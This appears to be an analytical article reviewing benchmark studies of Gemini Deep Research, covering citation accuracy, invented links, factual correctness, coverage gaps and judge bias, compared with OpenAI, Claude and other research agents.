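Gemini's evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims. Part of it also depends on the other reports in the comparison, so it doesn't mean that 46% of Gemini's citations were correct. Gemini came closest to the leaders on answering the question, so its reports mostly covered what the user had asked for, but with weaker evidence and analysis.

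Gemini was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it ran on a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line, while ChatGPT ran on GPT-6 and Claude on Opus 5, both at very high reasoning settings. Subscribers have been able to choose a Pro model for Deep Research since at least January 2026, so the result may not reflect the best report they can get.

Wu and Zhu also had a stake in the result, because both worked on LongCat-DeepResearch, the second-place system, which is made by the Chinese company Meituan. In another table in the same paper, covering seven systems, LongCat scores only 68.77. Five of its six rivals have identical scores for answering the question in both tables, while LongCat's rises, so Meituan's system apparently got a fresh set of reports and most of the others did not. This matters little for Gemini, which would have come second to last even without LongCat in the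 ranking. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar gap on an in-house test, 42.49 for Gemini against 76.59 for ChatGPT, but that test is by the same team, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

The evidence scores are a bigger problem because they are the least reliable part of the study. A member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5.5 agreed with this reviewer's overall preference on 69 pairs, but with the reviewer's judgment of the evidence on only 47. The low ranking seems more reliable. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other judges, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their published correlations imply that Gemini Deep Research came last of four systems with every judge. The Flash version was probably well behind the best rivals in autumn 2026, though the size of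 the gap in evidence is uncertain.

### How often the cited page supports the sentence

The best-known figures come from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote its 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers collected Gemini's reports in late April 2025, when Deep Research ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A language model first split each report into pairs, each consisting of a statement and the page cited for it. When several statements with the same link gave the same fact, it kept only one. It then read the page and decided whether the page supported the statement. For a single report:

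citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ all pairs

Gemini's published score, averaged over the 100 tasks, was 81.44%, behind Perplexity at 90.24% and Grok at 83.59% but ahead of OpenAI at 77.96%. Its reports also averaged 111.21 supported citations each, by far the most of any system.

To check the method, Du and colleagues compared the model's decisions with people's on a small sample of 100 pairs. The model agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts.

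For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the Gemini and OpenAI products 100 prompts in July 2025. A model had written each prompt so that a published survey of academic research would answer it well. Gemini again ran on 2.5 Pro. Its cited statements matched their sources 72.94% of the time, compared with 78.87% for OpenAI.

Percentages hide how many bad citations a reader has to find. The table below converts them into approximate numbers per report.

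| Study and system | Citation accuracy | Supported per report | Unsupported per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: Gemini | 81.44% | 111 | 25 |
| Du and colleagues: OpenAI | 77.96% | 41 | 12 |
| Du and colleagues: Perplexity | 90.24% | 31 | 3 |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini | 72.94% | 70 | 26 |
| Li and colleagues: OpenAI | 78.87% | 70 | 19 |

In DeepResearch Bench, Gemini's reports had nearly three times as many supported citations as OpenAI's and about twice as many unsupported ones. In ReportBench, Gemini had no real advantage in supported statements and still had more unsupported ones. In both tests, a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported citations. A reader who only needs leads might accept that for the extra material, but a shorter report would be better for someone who has to vouch for every line.

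The two studies reached opposite results on whether Gemini or OpenAI's product cites more accurately. DeepResearch Bench used a Google model to judge the citations and found Google's more accurate, while ReportBench used an OpenAI model and found the reverse. It may be a coincidence that each product did better when its own company's model was the judge, since the questions were different too, but it is a good reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

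DeepResearch Bench also ranked Gemini first for the overall quality of its reports, with 48.88 against 46.98 for OpenAI. Google's influence was greater here, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and scored every report against a reference report that Gemini Deep Research had written. A report as good as the reference scores 50. The ranking still has some value, since the judge's preferences matched those of human experts in 71% of comparisons, slightly more often than the experts matched each other. But using Gemini's own reports as the reference gave it an advantage.

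### Links that lead nowhere

A citation can also fail because the page doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in the reports stored by DeepResearch Bench. Of 11,309 links from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, 18.5% didn't work, compared with 10.1% of OpenAI's.

Web pages often disappear, so the researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page. By this measure, 13.3% of Gemini's links were invented, about 15 per report, compared with 3.5% of OpenAI's, between one and two per report.

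Rao and colleagues count a link as invented if it is dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. The archive doesn't save every page, so the count could include real pages that have since gone offline. They still consider their figures conservative, partly because they left out links that blocked their software. Incomplete archiving affects all the systems, so it probably doesn't explain why Gemini's rate of invented links was almost four times OpenAI's.

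The research process seems more at fault than the underlying model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary search tool invented only 4.8% of its links. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent combining many pages may merge their addresses into a plausible new one, but they couldn't confirm this without access to Google's system.

Dead links are at least easy to catch, since a reader can find them by clicking. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a simple link checker and let it correct its answers, the share of broken links fell from 6.1% to 0.1%. They tested this with ordinary search, not Deep Research, but the method isn't specific to short answers.

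### A much harsher audit

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) reported far worse results. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Deep Research scored 79.1%. At the time, Gemini subscribers were using 2.5 Pro and free users were using 2.5 Flash.

Little of the difference from DeepResearch Bench comes from how the two studies define citation accuracy. Both count each link from a statement to a page separately, so if only one of a sentence's three links supports it, the sentence scores one out of three.

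The questions probably explain more. Of the 303 questions, 168 came from a website about public controversies, and many had a loaded premise, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Answers to such questions consist largely of arguments, and it is harder to find a page that clearly supports an argument than one that confirms a date. The audit also penalised one-sided answers, which Gemini gave to 80.1% of the debate questions and GPT-5 to 54.7%. This is a weakness for anyone researching a controversy, but it matters little for a factual request such as a list of lidar prices.

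The audit's other measures are strict by design. One of them, source necessity, is the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support its statements. If three pages confirm the same price, only one counts as necessary. Gemini scored 33.1%, or about 11 of the 33 sources it listed per answer. A low score can mean that the list is padded, but it can also mean that several pages independently confirm the same fact, which a careful reader would welcome.

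The audit also found that 53.6% of Gemini's relevant statements had no support in any listed source. This figure includes statements without a citation, so it would tend to be higher than one based on cited statements alone. It also rests on only about three statements per answer, because the researchers found about 24 in each and considered 12.4% of them relevant. ReportBench had found about 146 statements per Gemini report a month earlier. The questions were different, but a sixfold gap suggests that the browser script used to collect the answers may have missed most of each report.

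Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. According to the table, Gemini's answers had about five citations each, yet they supposedly cited about 28 of the 33 sources they listed. The model's judgments of factual support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 checks). Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give good reason to distrust Gemini's answers to loaded questions, but their 40.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often citations in ordinary reports are wrong.

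### Whether the statements are true

Far fewer studies check whether statements are true, because that means looking beyond the cited page. ReportBench checked the truth of statements without citations. Two Gemini models with web access each checked every statement three times, and the majority of the six votes decided the result. They accepted 92.21% of Gemini's uncited statements and 95.83% of OpenAI's, or about four false statements per Gemini report and between one and two per OpenAI report.

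Uncited statements were therefore true more often than cited statements matched their sources. This isn't a reason to prefer sentences without links, because uncited sentences may make easier, more familiar claims, and many cited statements that failed the matching test may be true. The study only shows that bad citations are a separate fault from false statements and are more common.

### Weak sources and missing material

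ReportBench also compared the sources in each report with the reference list of the expert survey behind the prompt. Of Gemini's references, 14.5% were on the experts' list, compared with 38.5% of OpenAI's. But Gemini averaged 32.42 references per report and OpenAI 9.89, so both found only about four or five of the experts' sources per report, and most of Gemini's extra references were ones the experts hadn't used. (The paper's text at one point calls the per-report totals cited statements, but the table shows they are references.)

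Some of those extra sources may be good, since no survey cites every useful paper. Both products' low coverage of the literature is more worrying. The surveys had 153 references on average, and Gemini found 3.6% of them and OpenAI 3.3%. A student who took either report for a complete review of the field would be badly misled, even though a report written in minutes can't be expected to match a full academic survey.

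DeepResearch Bench II, a 2026 successor to the original test, checks whether a report contains the facts that experts included in their own reports. According to figures reprinted in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research scored 39.09% on recall of these facts, up from 34.91% for the 2.5 Pro version and close to the 39.98% of OpenAI's o3 agent. The newer Gemini agent's reports still lacked about 60% of what the experts had included.

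Huang and colleagues ran their own test of coverage with 144 questions based on Wikipedia. They didn't include Gemini Deep Research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Google's current developer agents, scored 45.5% with an ordinary search tool. The best of the 16 systems, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04%. Wikipedia is an odd standard for professional research, and there may be sensible reasons to leave things out of a good report. Still, omissions appear to be a general weakness of these tools, and checking citations can't reveal them.

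### Uneven results and repeated runs

Averages can also hide large differences between reports. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's o3 on 70 tasks typical of management consulting. Gemini had the best report on about 26 tasks, more than either rival, and passed every factual check on 14.3% of tasks, also the highest share. But it received the most zeros on individual criteria, 74 against 62 for Claude and 35 for o3. The highest overall score went to o3 because it failed badly less often. Gemini might therefore suit a consultant who can discard a poor report, but o3 might be better for one who needs a dependable first draft.

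Results can also vary when a user asks the same question again, as they did in Google's test of short answers. CompareDR and DeepTRACE used one report per question from each system, so their scores don't measure how much results vary between runs.

A difference between two long reports on the same question isn't always an error. Wu and colleagues give the example of two systems that researched Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimated the future size of the market and the other described groups of customers, and both reports addressed the question. Two runs of Gemini could differ in the same way. But if they give different figures for the same thing, the reader knows to check the citations for those figures first.

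### Google's own evidence

Google has tried to address these problems. It trained the December 2025 agent to reduce hallucinations, and in April 2026 it reported an internal comparison in which experts favoured the new agent over the December one. The improvement may well be real, since the new agent also did much better on tests with short, checkable answers.

The comparison was only between Google's agent and its predecessor, so it can't show how the agent compares with ChatGPT or Claude. It also measured experts' preferences, not error rates. If the new agent reduced unsupported citations from 25 per report to 15, for example, experts could rightly prefer it, but readers would still have to find the remaining 15.

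Experts can also miss errors. Yukun Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had specialists with PhD-level knowledge judge claims from deep research reports without assistance. The specialists were right only 60.8% of the time on a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence from an AI checker that disagreed with the existing verdicts. A single expert reading is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate, and a comparison based on such readings could easily favor a report that only looks more thorough.
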